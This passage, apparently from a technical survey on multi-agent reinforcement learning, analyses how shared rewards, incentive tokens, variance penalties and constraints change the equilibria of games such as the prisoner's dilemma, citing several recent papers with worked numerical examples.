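In the middle range, each agent's best response is the opposite of the other's action, so there are two pure equilibria, each with one cooperator and one defector. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability (4w − 1)/(1 + w). This probability rises from 0 at w = 1/4 to 1 at w = 2/3, so the mixed equilibrium moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. At w = 1/2 the probability is 2/3 and the expected total is 5.11.

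At the boundaries, some agents are indifferent and there are infinitely many equilibria. For example, at w = 1/4, one agent can defect while the other cooperates with any probability. A designer should therefore choose a weight well inside a range.

In the middle range, the cooperator earns 0, less than the 1 it earned under mutual defection. This is easy to misread as partial success because the total rises from 2 to 5. The loss also doesn't show in the modified reward the cooperator trains on, which is 2.5 at w = 1/2, compared with 1.5 if both defected. Logging each agent's original reward separately would reveal it.

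Changing the lone defector's payoff can reverse the order of the boundaries. If the lone defector earns 3.5 instead of 5, cooperating becomes the best response to a cooperator at w = 1/6, but to a defector only at w = 0.4. Between those weights, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so the outcome depends on where learning starts. If the lone defector earns 4, both boundaries are at w = 1/3, and the only equilibrium changes directly from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

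### When only one agent's reward changes

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used the version with a payoff of 4 and changed only one agent's reward. Two copies of a small language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, played repeated games by answering with one token per round. When both learned in the ordinary way, they ended at mutual defection and earned 1.00 each per round.

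The experiment then replaced one of them with a "shaper", an agent trained to influence how its opponent learns. The opponent updated its policy after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, so its training took into account how its play affected the opponent's later behaviour. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. With the original payoffs, it learned to exploit its opponent, earning 3.96 per round to the opponent's 0.10. These are averages over five training runs, with 100 test games for each trained pair.

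To encourage cooperation, Garcia Segura and colleagues tried rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, equivalent to w = 1 for the shaper and w = 0 for its opponent. They report in a footnote, without figures, that this moved the equilibrium to an asymmetric outcome in which the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. Cooperating always adds 2 to the shaper's reward, because the sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. But the opponent still earns 4 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by cooperating, so it defects, and the shaper gets 0 in the original payoffs.

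The main cooperative experiment instead raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left everything else unchanged. All runs with a shaper reached mutual cooperation, with average rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its opponent. Two ordinary learners still defected in this game and earned 1.00 each.

Cooperation depended on repeated play and on the shaper's influence over its opponent's learning, not just on the bonus. In a single round with the bonus, the opponent would still gain 1 by defecting, and the shaper would then prefer to defect too, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium. A designer who gave the same bonus to an ordinary learner should not expect the same outcome.

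### How large the weight has to be

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give a general formula for the weight needed to make the outcome with the highest total reward an equilibrium. They add α times the total reward of all players to each player's own reward. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some pure equilibrium (one where nobody randomises) has the highest possible total.

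Let s be a joint action with the highest total, let uᵢ be player i's reward and let U be the total. The appeal factor of a deviation to sᵢ′ is

AFᵢ(sᵢ′, s) = [uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)] / [U(s) − U(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ)].

A deviation's appeal factor is the player's gain divided by the loss in total reward, another case of G/L. The weight must be at least the largest appeal factor among the profitable deviations from s. If several joint actions share the highest total, the designer can choose the one that needs the smallest weight. The designer must exclude any joint action that a player could profitably leave for another with the same total, because the loss in total reward would be zero.

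In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a player that leaves mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2. Because the total includes the player's own reward, adding α times the total is equivalent, apart from rescaling, to adding w = α/(1 + α) times the other players' rewards. Setting α = 2 gives w = 2/3, which agrees with the boundary above.

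The required weight w can rise or fall as a group grows. In one prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises every other player's by 2. The formula gives w = 1/2 for two players but only 1/18 for ten, because each act of cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that is doubled and split equally. The required w rises from 1/3 with four players to 4/9 with ten, because contributors get back a smaller part of what they put in.

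For some games, no finite α is enough. Apt and Schäfer give an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or edge. If both choose heads or tails, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 when they match and loses 1 when they don't. If either chooses edge, both lose 1. The best total is 0, which occurs whenever neither chooses edge. But the loser can then gain 2 by switching between heads and tails. The switch leaves the total at 0, so adding any multiple of the total to each player's payoff doesn't discourage it. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose edge, with a total of −2.

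An infinite α corresponds to w = 1, where every agent values the others' rewards as much as its own. If mixed equilibria are allowed, the selfishness level drops from infinity to 0, because when both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by deviating and the expected total is 0.

The selfishness level can also be infinite when agents choose from a continuous range. In a model of shared resource overuse, each agent takes an amount xᵢ between 0 and 1 and earns xᵢ(1 − X), where X is the total taken, or nothing if X exceeds 1. The group earns the most when X = 1/2. If an agent takes slightly more than its share of that total, it gains roughly in proportion to the excess, while the group loses in proportion to the square of the excess. So for any weight w below 1, the agent still benefits from a small enough excess.

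Sharing rewards can still help a lot in this game. With two agents, there is an equilibrium in which each takes 1/(3 + w). As w rises from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, total use falls from 0.667 to 0.571 to 0.513, and total reward rises from 0.222 to 0.245 to 0.2498, close to the maximum of 0.25. So equilibria can move gradually when actions are continuous, and an infinite selfishness level may mean only that sharing cannot reach the exact optimum.

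A finite selfishness level guarantees only that some equilibrium is optimal. In the prisoner's dilemma where a lone defector earns 3.5, for example, mutual defection can remain an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. Sometimes a bad equilibrium remains at every weight. If two players earn 1 each when both choose A and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is always an equilibrium, because neither player can change anyone's reward by switching alone.

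### Estimating the weight by training

The formula requires a list of all outcomes and deviations, which is impractical for a large Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weight by training agents at different levels of reward sharing. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n agents, this is equivalent to a weight of w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s).

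The method starts with agents trained without sharing, which have probably learned to act selfishly, and then lowers s in steps. The estimate is the largest s at which the total reward is not significantly worse than the best found. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder. If the agents still move to cooperation, they are less likely to be stuck in a bad equilibrium.

In one of the seven-agent games, the average total reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. Keeping only 25% or 22% did not raise it further. The jump between 33% and 29% puts the critical weight between 1/3 and 0.4. This estimate is rough because there were only five training runs per level. It also depends on the learning algorithm, since the required weight would look larger than it is if the algorithm failed to find a cooperative policy.

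Agents can sometimes resolve a social dilemma while giving away less of their reward if they share it unequally. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) lets each agent give different fractions to different partners, which raised the fraction that every agent could keep from 3/5 to 3/4 in one three-player game.

### The smallest change that produces a chosen equilibrium

A designer can also start from the desired joint policy and look for rewards that produce it. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer can change the reward for each joint action separately, but not the transitions between states. The goal is to make the chosen joint policy the only equilibrium while changing the rewards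 as little as possible, measured, for example, by the sum of the absolute changes.

In a one-step game, a joint policy is the only equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold:

- Every action that a player uses earns it the same expected reward against the other's policy.
- Every action that a player does not use earns it strictly less.
- The table of rewards for the used actions, extended by a column of −1s, a row of 1s and a 0 in the corner, is an invertible matrix. This rules out other equilibria that mix the same actions.

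The third condition requires both players to use the same number of actions. If player 1 randomises between two actions while player 2 always plays one, player 1 must earn the same from both actions. Player 1 could then shift its probabilities slightly without giving player 2 a reason to change, which would produce another equilibrium.

For a Markov game with H steps and rewards between −b and b, Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable modification exists if and only if, in each state at each step, the two players use the same number of actions, and the designer accepts some game value strictly between −Hb and Hb. Here, an equilibrium must hold from every state, including states that play never reaches.

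The Relax and Perturb algorithm has two stages. It first drops the invertibility condition and requires unused actions to be worse by at least a small margin. With the desired policy fixed, the remaining conditions are linear in the rewards and state values, so a standard solver can find the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies them. The algorithm then adds a small random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game whose only equilibrium is the desired policy, which makes the matrix invertible with probability 1. Because this random change is smaller than the margin, it cannot make an unused action attractive.

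For cost functions such as the sum of absolute changes, the extra cost shrinks at least proportionally as the margins shrink. One-step games with 512 actions per player took about 10 seconds on a laptop.

One test started from a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors. At its equilibrium, players choose two actions with probability 1/3 each and the other three with probability 1/9 each. Changing one pair of rewards from ±1 to ±3 made it optimal to choose all five equally often, which is easier for people to remember.

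Whether a reward change is small depends on whether the designer counts it once or every time the changed reward occurs. In zero-sum matching pennies, player 1 earns 1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. Raising player 1's reward for heads against tails from −1 to 1.1 makes both playing heads the only equilibrium. Counted once, the change is 2.1. Counted each time it occurs, the total at equilibrium is zero, because the players never reach the changed outcome.

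The method needs exact knowledge of the rewards and transitions, and it does not cover games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players can gain. Wu and colleagues leave games with more players or partly shared interests for future work. If the chosen policy is mixed, many learning rules keep moving around the equilibrium instead of settling on it, although for some the average play over time approaches it.

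### Why a tuned weight fails when rewards are rescaled

A fixed penalty or bonus can stop working if the other rewards change in size. Multiplying the robots' original rewards by 10 raises the critical penalty for going fast together from 2 to 20, so a penalty of 2.5 no longer removes this equilibrium. Rewards can change in size when a system moves from simulation to real hardware, when sensors wear out or when demand shifts.

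Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse this problem for MATE, a method in which agents reward each other with tokens of fixed value x. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for a lone defector and S for a lone cooperator. MATE raises R to R + 2x and S to S + x, lowers T to T − x and leaves P unchanged. Cooperating is a best response to a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and to a defector if S + x ≥ P. Both hold if

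x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}.

Their example has R = −1, P = −2, T = 0 and S = −3, so x must be at least 1, the value that MATE normally uses. If the original rewards double while x stays at 1, mutual defection is an equilibrium alongside mutual cooperation. If they more than triple, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Scaling the rewards doesn't change the strategic problem, but it makes the fixed token too small to solve it.

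Altmann and colleagues explain in a short conference version that normalising the agents' returns does not help, because it leaves the ratio between rewards and incentives unchanged. Sharing a fraction of rewards is more robust, since the boundaries of 1/4 and 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma stay the same if all rewards grow tenfold. But if only agent 2's rewards grow tenfold, a weight of 0.1 affects agent 1 as a weight of 1 did before and barely affects agent 2, so agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects.

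The proposed remedy, DRIVE, replaces the fixed token with differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it received. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own reward.

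With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, a lone defector sends 5, and its partner, which has been averaging 0, replies with −5. This swaps their rewards, leaving the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 5. Two cooperators still get 3 each, and two defectors get 1. Cooperating now yields more than defecting against either kind of partner, with 3 rather than 0 against a cooperator and 5 rather than 1 against a defector. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to them leaves these comparisons unchanged.

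The experiments used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents, and a harvesting game with 12. Each method had 20 runs per setting, each lasting 4,000 training rounds. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached similar levels of cooperation in the coin and harvesting games. The experiments then varied the reward scale during training. It rose steadily to five times the original, decayed to about 2% of it, changed in steps starting at ten times the original, or oscillated by shrinking amounts.

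The first three patterns had no significant effect on DRIVE. When rewards oscillated, its cooperation dipped as they came close to zero and then recovered. MATE maintained its cooperation only in the harvesting game with steadily rising rewards. In the other cases, its cooperation fell significantly, sometimes below that of agents with no incentive scheme.

MATE fails when rewards decay, even though the formula predicts that x = 1 should remain sufficient, because smaller rewards lower the required token. A weight above the critical value gives the game the right equilibrium, but an incentive much larger than the task rewards may still disrupt learning.

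DRIVE depends on honest participation. An agent that defects and sends no request keeps the full reward of 5, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If agents can learn whether to take part in the exchange, the original dilemma returns. False replies can also impose undeserved penalties. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and do not claim that learning always converges to cooperation.

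The guarantee also assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. Suppose agent 2 alone receives an extra 4 in every outcome, which does not affect its choices in the original game. When both cooperate, agent 1 earns 3 and agent 2 earns 7 before the exchange. Agent 2 then subtracts 4 for its reply to agent 1 and another 4 for agent 1's reply to it, which leaves −1. If agent 2 defects alone and only it sends a request, as the paper assumes for a lone defector, it ends up with 0, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

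## Variance terms: when a penalty removes every equilibrium

A designer who wants steady or evenly shared rewards may subtract a variance term from each agent's reward. Unlike a collision penalty, this term can leave a game with no equilibrium, even when its weight is tiny. "Variance" is used for at least three quantities, and whether the game still has an equilibrium depends on which one the designer subtracts.

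The spread across agents at one step is the average squared distance of their rewards from the mean reward at that step. The variance of one agent's return measures how much its total reward differs from run to run. For the variance of a team's rewards over time, Xia (2025), in *Team Variance Optimization of n-Player Stochastic Games with Separately Controlled Chains*, takes each agent's squared distance from the team's long-run mean, averages it over time and adds up the results. The three can disagree, as two agents playing for ten steps illustrate:

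| Rewards at each step | Spread at one step | Variance of each agent's total | Team variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns earning 2 while the other earns 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A shared coin toss gives both 2 or both 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Agent 1 always earns 2 and agent 2 always earns 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The spread in rewards at one step depends only on the state and the joint action, so a designer can include it in the step reward. The modified game is then an ordinary Markov game, and the 1964 existence theorem of Fink and Takahashi still applies, but the term may not have the desired effect. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets 0. The spread is 6.25 when one agent defects alone and 0 otherwise. Subtracting it with a weight of 0.32 or more makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.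 Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every weight, because an agent that switches to cooperation alone loses 1 and also incurs the penalty for unequal rewards.

The other two variances cannot be written as part of a step reward. An agent's expected reward is linear in its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state. A variance also contains the square of an expected reward, so it is not linear. The occupancy measure may not determine the variance of returns at all. If the agents in the second row toss their coin once at the start and keep the result for all ten steps, they still earn 2 half the time on average, but the variance of each agent's total rises from 10 to 100.

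### Why the penalty discourages randomising

Suppose an agent in a one-step game receives a random payoff X and maximises E[X] − β Var(X), where β is the penalty weight. Since Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])², its objective is

J = E[X] − βE[X²] + β(E[X])².

Let x be the probability that the agent takes the first of two actions. With the other agents' policies fixed, E[X] and E[X²] are both linear in x. The last term of J adds the square of a linear function, so J is convex in x (its graph is straight or curves upwards). Mixing the two actions is therefore never worth more than taking the better one.

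*Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, 2010) proves this for any number of actions. On the line between two strategies, the second derivative of J is 2β times the squared difference in their expected payoffs. An agent will therefore randomise in equilibrium only between actions that have the same expected payoff and the same variance, whereas without the penalty equal expected payoffs are enough.

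### A game left with no equilibrium

The row player wants to match the column player's action, and the column player wants to avoid a match. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays action 1 | Column plays action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays action 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays action 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let x and y be the probabilities that the row and column players, respectively, play action 1. Row expects 2y from action 1 and 1 − y from action 2, so it is indifferent at y = 1/3. Column expects 1 − x from action 1 and x from action 2, so it is indifferent at x = 1/2. No pure outcome is stable, and the only equilibrium is (x, y) = (1/2, 1/3).

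Now subtract β times the variance of row's payoff from row's objective, with β above 0, and leave column's unchanged.

1. Row never randomises. If y is not 1/3, row's actions have different expected payoffs, J curves strictly upwards and only a pure action can be best. If y = 1/3, both actions have an expected payoff of 2/3, but the variance is 8/9 for action 1 and 2/9 for action 2, so row plays action 2.
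2. No pure choice by row is stable. If row plays action 1, column's only best response is action 2, and row then prefers action 2. If row plays action 2, column's only best response is action 1, and row then prefers action 1. Pure outcomes have no variance, so the penalty does not affect these comparisons.

The modified game therefore has no equilibrium, however small β is. The old equilibrium, (1/2, 1/3), is still an approximate one. Row's objective there is 2/3 − 5β/9, and switching to action 2 would raise it by β/3, to 2/3 − 2β/9. Column gains nothing by deviating. At β = 0.03, neither agent can gain more than 0.01, a difference few training runs could detect.

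At larger weights, gradients can mislead a learner that follows them. With β = 1, both players' gradients are zero at x = 1/2 and y ≈ 0.577, but x = 1/2 is row's worst response to that y. It is worth 0.045 to row, while either pure action is worth 0.179.

### How common the problem is

Vincent Crawford published the first game of this kind in 1990. Brautbar and colleagues proved that if a two-player game's payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution and both players weigh variance in this way, then with probability 1 the game has no equilibrium in which anyone randomises. Games like Crawford's are therefore not rare exceptions that a tiny change in the payoffs would repair. For a player to mix actions, the opponent's probabilities would have to give those actions equal mean payoffs and equal variances, and the opponent generally has too few probabilities to adjust to do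 both.

In a one-step game with fixed payoffs, pure equilibria survive a variance penalty of any weight, because neither they nor pure deviations from them have any variance. In the first example game, the penalty keeps the equilibria where both robots go slow or both go fast, and removes only the mixed one. A penalty can therefore remove every equilibrium of such a game only if the game has no pure equilibrium. This is true of one in eight two-by-two games with random payoffs, because best responses cycle in two of the 16 equally likely patterns.

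Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, reported that almost all games between risk-averse players have no mixed equilibrium. They also reported that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NP-complete for several ways of measuring risk, so no fast general method is known. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, found gaps in the hardness proof for two players who weigh variance, and quote Fiat and Papadimitriou acknowledging them. They also point out that mean minus variance does not satisfy the strict form of convexity that the "almost all games" result depends on, so the theorem by Brautbar and colleagues is the one to use for variance penalties.

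Mavronicolas and Monien study players who minimise expected cost plus γ times the cost's variance or standard deviation. They give a new proof that, for any fixed γ above 0, deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers in the game are small. With many players, the problem is hard even when each has only two actions. A designer who adds a variance penalty to a large game therefore cannot count on a quick test of whether an equilibrium remains.

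### Leaving out an agent's own randomness

A variance penalty can remove every equilibrium when it penalises an agent for the variance that its own randomising creates. One remedy is to have a third party draw the actions and recommend one to each player. Brautbar and colleagues prove that every game has a correlated equilibrium under such a penalty if each player assesses its risk after learning its recommended action.

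In the row and column game, row then values action 1 at 2y − 4βy(1 − y) and action 2 at (1 − y) − βy(1 − y). They are equal when

3y − 1 = 3βy(1 − y).

With β = 1, this gives y = 1/√3, or about 0.577. If the third party independently draws row's action with x = 1/2 and column's with y = 1/√3, neither player gains by disobeying. Equilibrium returns only because row no longer counts the draw of its own action as risk, not because the players' actions are correlated.

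Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, prove that an equilibrium exists without needing a third party. Their agents are averse to randomness from opponents and the environment, but not from their own choice of action. For a variance penalty, this means averaging row's payoff over row's own action before taking the variance. Row then expects 2x if column plays action 1 and 1 − x if column plays action 2, and the variance is y(1 − y)(3x − 1)². Subtracting this variance makes row's objective concave in x, which restores an equilibrium. With β = 1, the equilibrium is again x = 1/2 and y ≈ 0.577.

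The penalty raises the total variance of row's payoff from 0.56 in the original equilibrium to 0.74 in this one. Row dislikes the gamble in action 1, so column has to play action 1 more often to keep row indifferent.

The theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues covers convex risk measures, which never rate a payoff as worse if it is at least as high in every case. Mean minus variance breaks this rule. With a variance weight of β = 1, an agent would refuse a free 50% chance of winning 10, because the expected gain is 5 and the variance is 25, giving a score of −20 compared with 0 for refusing. The existence argument still works for variance, but an agent may throw away reward to keep its returns steady.

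Mazumdar and colleagues also assume that agents make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. If the agents are risk-averse and error-prone in suitable proportions, which do not depend on the payoffs, an algorithm can compute an equilibrium in polynomial time. In 13 games from experimental economics, equilibria with such proportions matched people's average play to within 1%.

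### Convex Markov games

For games with many states, a general test of which added terms are safe comes from Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*. Agent i's occupancy measure is

μᵢ(s, aᵢ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aᵢ,ₜ = aᵢ),

the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action aᵢ. In a convex Markov game, each agent's objective can be any continuous function of its own occupancy measure and the others' policies, provided it is concave in the occupancy measure. The name comes from the equivalent practice of minimising a convex loss. An ordinary Markov game is the special case in which the objective is linear.

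Gemp and colleagues prove that every such game has an equilibrium in which each agent follows a single stationary policy, which may randomise over actions. The usual proof for Markov games requires each agent's set of best responses to be convex, meaning that any average of two best responses is also a best response. In these games the set may not be convex, but the new proof requires only that it can be shrunk continuously to a point without leaving the original set.

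An entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for spreading its time over many states and actions, is concave and meets the condition. So does a penalty on the squared gap between two frequencies, because it is the negative of the square of a linear function. A return-variance penalty fails the condition because it adds the square of the expected return to the objective. In a one-step game, the occupancy measure is the probability of each action, so the row and column game is an example of this failure. The theorem therefore cannot be extended to cover all variance penalties.

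Adding enough entropy can compensate. In the row and column game, give row a bonus of τ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The second derivative of its objective is then

2β(3y − 1)² − τ/(x(1 − x)).

The first term is at most 8β and the second subtracts at least 4τ, so the objective is concave whenever τ ≥ 2β, and an equilibrium exists. With β = 1 and τ = 2, the equilibrium is again x = 1/2 and y ≈ 0.577. The bonus has to grow with the penalty, so a small entropy bonus added for exploration may not be enough.

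*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the framework to objectives that depend on every agent's occupancy measure, such as how evenly a team covers an area. The objective must be jointly concave in all of these measures, which excludes, for example, the product of two agents' frequencies. If every state is visited with positive probability, a joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when no agent can improve its objective to first order by slightly changing its own policy. The paper uses this result to give a simpler proof that equilibria exist, and also proves that some joint policy is an equilibrium from every starting state.

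This characterisation makes gradient methods more trustworthy than with a variance penalty, where the gradient vanished at the row player's worst response. For potential games, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by deviating, Barakat and colleagues prove that policy gradient brings the average deviation gain below ε in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². When agents must estimate gradients from sampled play, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε⁴ with a simulator that can start from any state. Neither result guarantees that learning converges in general games.

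### Fairness and safety terms in experiments

Gemp and colleagues tested a fairness term in a repeated battle of the sexes, in which two players choose each day between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they attend the same concert, the player who prefers it earns 3 and the other earns 2. If they attend different concerts, both earn nothing. Each player's objective includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between the share of time they spend together at Bach and the share they spend together at Stravinsky. In all ten runs, each player chose its favourite 60% of the time, regardless of what had happened the day before. The two shares differed by at most 0.00002, and no player could gain more than 0.000025 by deviating.

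This outcome is fair but wasteful. The players meet at each concert 24% of the time and miss each other 52% of the time, so each earns 1.2 per evening on average. Taking turns would be just as fair and earn each player 2.5. In the mixed equilibrium of the original one-step game, each player also chooses their favourite 60% of the time, so the term did not create a new equilibrium here.

The penalty did not remove the unfair equilibria either. Suppose player 1 always goes to Bach and player 2, who prefers Stravinsky, joins on a fraction g of evenings. Player 2's objective is about 2g − g², which is highest at g = 1, so both always going to Bach remains an equilibrium. The critical weight for this equilibrium is just above the weight of 1 used in the experiment. The ten fair runs are therefore better evidence of where the algorithm went from its random starting points than of what the penalty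 rules out.

In the safety experiment, two robots collected packages from a shared pickup point, where moving fast was dangerous if both were present. Each robot was penalized if it moved fast in that situation for more than 10% of all time steps, and the penalty was 100 times the excess. The robots moved fast in 69% of shared pickups without the penalty and 42% with it. The 42% does not necessarily exceed the limit, because shared pickups are only some of the time steps. If the robots chose independently at these rates, both would move fast in about 48% of shared pickups without the penalty and 18% with it. The largest deviation gain was 0.001 without the penalty and 0.034 with it.

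In both experiments, a central program minimised an upper bound on the deviation gains, using full knowledge of the transitions. Gemp and colleagues give no guarantee that this method converges. Separate agents learning from their own experience might settle on different policies.

### Teams that minimise a shared variance

A variance term is less dangerous if all agents share the same objective. A joint policy that is best for the team is then an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one agent would also improve the team's result, which is already as good as it can be. In the row and column game, by contrast, column always gained by upsetting row's choice.

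Xia studies teams that minimise team variance when each agent's state and reward depend only on its own actions. The objective splits into two parts:

team variance = Σᵢ Varᵢ + Σᵢ (mᵢ − m)²,

where Varᵢ is the variance of agent i's rewards over time, mᵢ is its mean reward and m is the team mean. The first part measures instability and the second unfairness. This explains why team variance was 2 in every row of the earlier table: the first two rows had only instability, and the third had only unfairness.

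Agents cannot treat (rᵢ − m)² as an ordinary step cost, because m depends on everyone's policy. Xia replaces m with a fixed number z. The result exceeds the true team variance by n(z − m)², where n is the number of agents, so minimising over both z and the policies gives the minimum team variance. For a fixed z, each agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with cost (rᵢ − z)², which has a deterministic optimal policy. Some deterministic stationary joint policy therefore minimises team variance and is an equilibrium.

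In each round, the learning algorithm sends all agents the current team mean. Each agent then improves its own policy as if that mean were fixed, without seeing the others' states, actions or rewards. Every round that changes a policy lowers the team variance, so the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. Xia applies it to microgrids that use batteries to smooth their exchange of wind power with the main grid.

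The algorithm stops at a local minimum or a stationary point, which may not be an equilibrium. Suppose two agents can each choose a constant reward of 0 or 2, and start with one at 0 and the other at 2. Both rewards are equally far from the mean of 1, and the algorithm keeps the current action in a tie. It therefore stops with a team variance of 2, although either agent could reduce the variance to 0 by switching. Xia expects ties like this to be rare. More fundamentally, the objective ignores the level of reward, so both agents earning 0 is as good as both earning 2.

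### Exponential risk and "equilibrium bias"

If agents have opposed interests, an alternative to variance is the entropic risk measure. A risk-averse agent with return R maximises

−(1/k) log E[e^(−kR)], where k > 0 sets how strongly it avoids risk.

For small k, this objective is approximately E[R] − (k/2)Var(R), which is expected reward with a variance penalty. In a one-step game, maximising the exact objective is the same as maximising the expected value of −e^(−kR), so we can replace each payoff R in the table with −e^(−kR). The result is an ordinary game and has an equilibrium. In the row and column game with k = 1 for row, the equilibrium moves from y = 1/3 to y ≈ 0.42, and x stays at 1/2. Using the variance approximation instead would remove the equilibrium.

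For Markov games with several steps, Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite an existence proof by Wei from 2019 and give an algorithm that learns Nash and correlated equilibria when agents differ in their attitudes to risk. Their main concern is how to measure its progress. A common measure, regret, takes the largest deviation gain of any agent in each episode and adds these up. Fei and Xu prove that the regret any algorithm must incur in the worst case grows with the factor

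Φ(k) = (e^(kH) − 1)/(kH),

where H is the number of steps per episode and k belongs to the most risk-sensitive agent. With H = 10, the factor is about 1.7 for k = 0.1 and 2,200 for k = 1. If a group contains both kinds of agent, a result that looks near-optimal for the group can leave the less sensitive agent with deviation gains over a thousand times larger than necessary.

Fei and Xu call this "equilibrium bias". In their example, each agent's reward depends only on its own choice between a good and a bad action. An algorithm can achieve near-optimal regret even if only the most risk-sensitive agent ever takes the good action. They correct for this by dividing each agent's deviation gain by its own factor Φ before taking the largest, and they prove that their algorithm is near-optimal by this measure too.

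## Constraints: which equilibria they keep, remove and create

Penalties, shared rewards and variance terms change what each agent tries to maximise, whereas a constraint leaves the rewards unchanged and removes some of the agents' options. Joint policies that break the constraint can no longer be equilibria. But agents also have fewer ways to deviate from the joint policies that remain, so some that were not equilibria before can become equilibria. Adding a constraint to rule out one bad outcome can therefore increase the total number of equilibria.

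### Constrained equilibrium

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with one or more costs, each with its own threshold. A joint policy π is feasible if Cⱼ(π), its expected total of cost j, is at most αⱼ for every j. When the other agents follow π₋ᵢ, agent i may choose only from the set

Kᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = all policies πᵢ for which (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is feasible.

A constrained equilibrium is a feasible joint policy π\* with

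Vᵢ(π\*) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every πᵢ in Kᵢ(π\*₋ᵢ).

This is the Nash equilibrium condition with fewer deviations to check. Alatur and colleagues also define an approximate version, in which no agent can gain more than ε from a feasible deviation.

The set Kᵢ can be empty. For example, if the other agents already exceed a shared budget, nothing agent i does will bring the total back under the limit.

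*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) traces games of this kind to a 1952 paper by Gérard Debreu. *Generalized Nash games and quasi-variational inequalities* (1991) lists "social equilibria" and "pseudo-Nash games" among the names for these games.

### What holds for every constraint

Constraints keep every original equilibrium that is feasible. No agent can gain by switching to any other policy, so none can gain by switching to a policy in Kᵢ. Likewise, when a designer tightens an existing constraint, any equilibrium under the looser limit remains an equilibrium if it is still feasible. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) prove both statements for correlated equilibria in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*.

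Constraints remove every infeasible original equilibrium, because a constrained equilibrium must be feasible by definition. This holds even if the joint policy exceeds the threshold by only a tiny amount.

A new equilibrium can arise only where a constraint binds. To see why, suppose that no constraint binds at a constrained equilibrium π\*, but that agent i could gain by switching to some forbidden policy πᵢ. Let agent i toss a biased coin before play starts, and follow πᵢ with probability ε and its old policy otherwise. Its expected reward is a weighted average of the two values, so it rises slightly for any ε above 0. Each expected cost is also a weighted average:

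(1 − ε)Cⱼ(π\*) + εCⱼ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ).

Since Cⱼ(π\*) is strictly below αⱼ, this average stays below αⱼ if ε is small enough. The coin toss is therefore a feasible deviation that raises agent i's expected reward, which contradicts the assumption that π\* is a constrained equilibrium. So if the constraints are slack at π\*, every agent is playing a best response in the original game, and π\* is an equilibrium of that game. Some ordinary policy that randomises state by state gives the same averages as the coin toss, because expected reward and cost are linear in the agent's occupancy measure.

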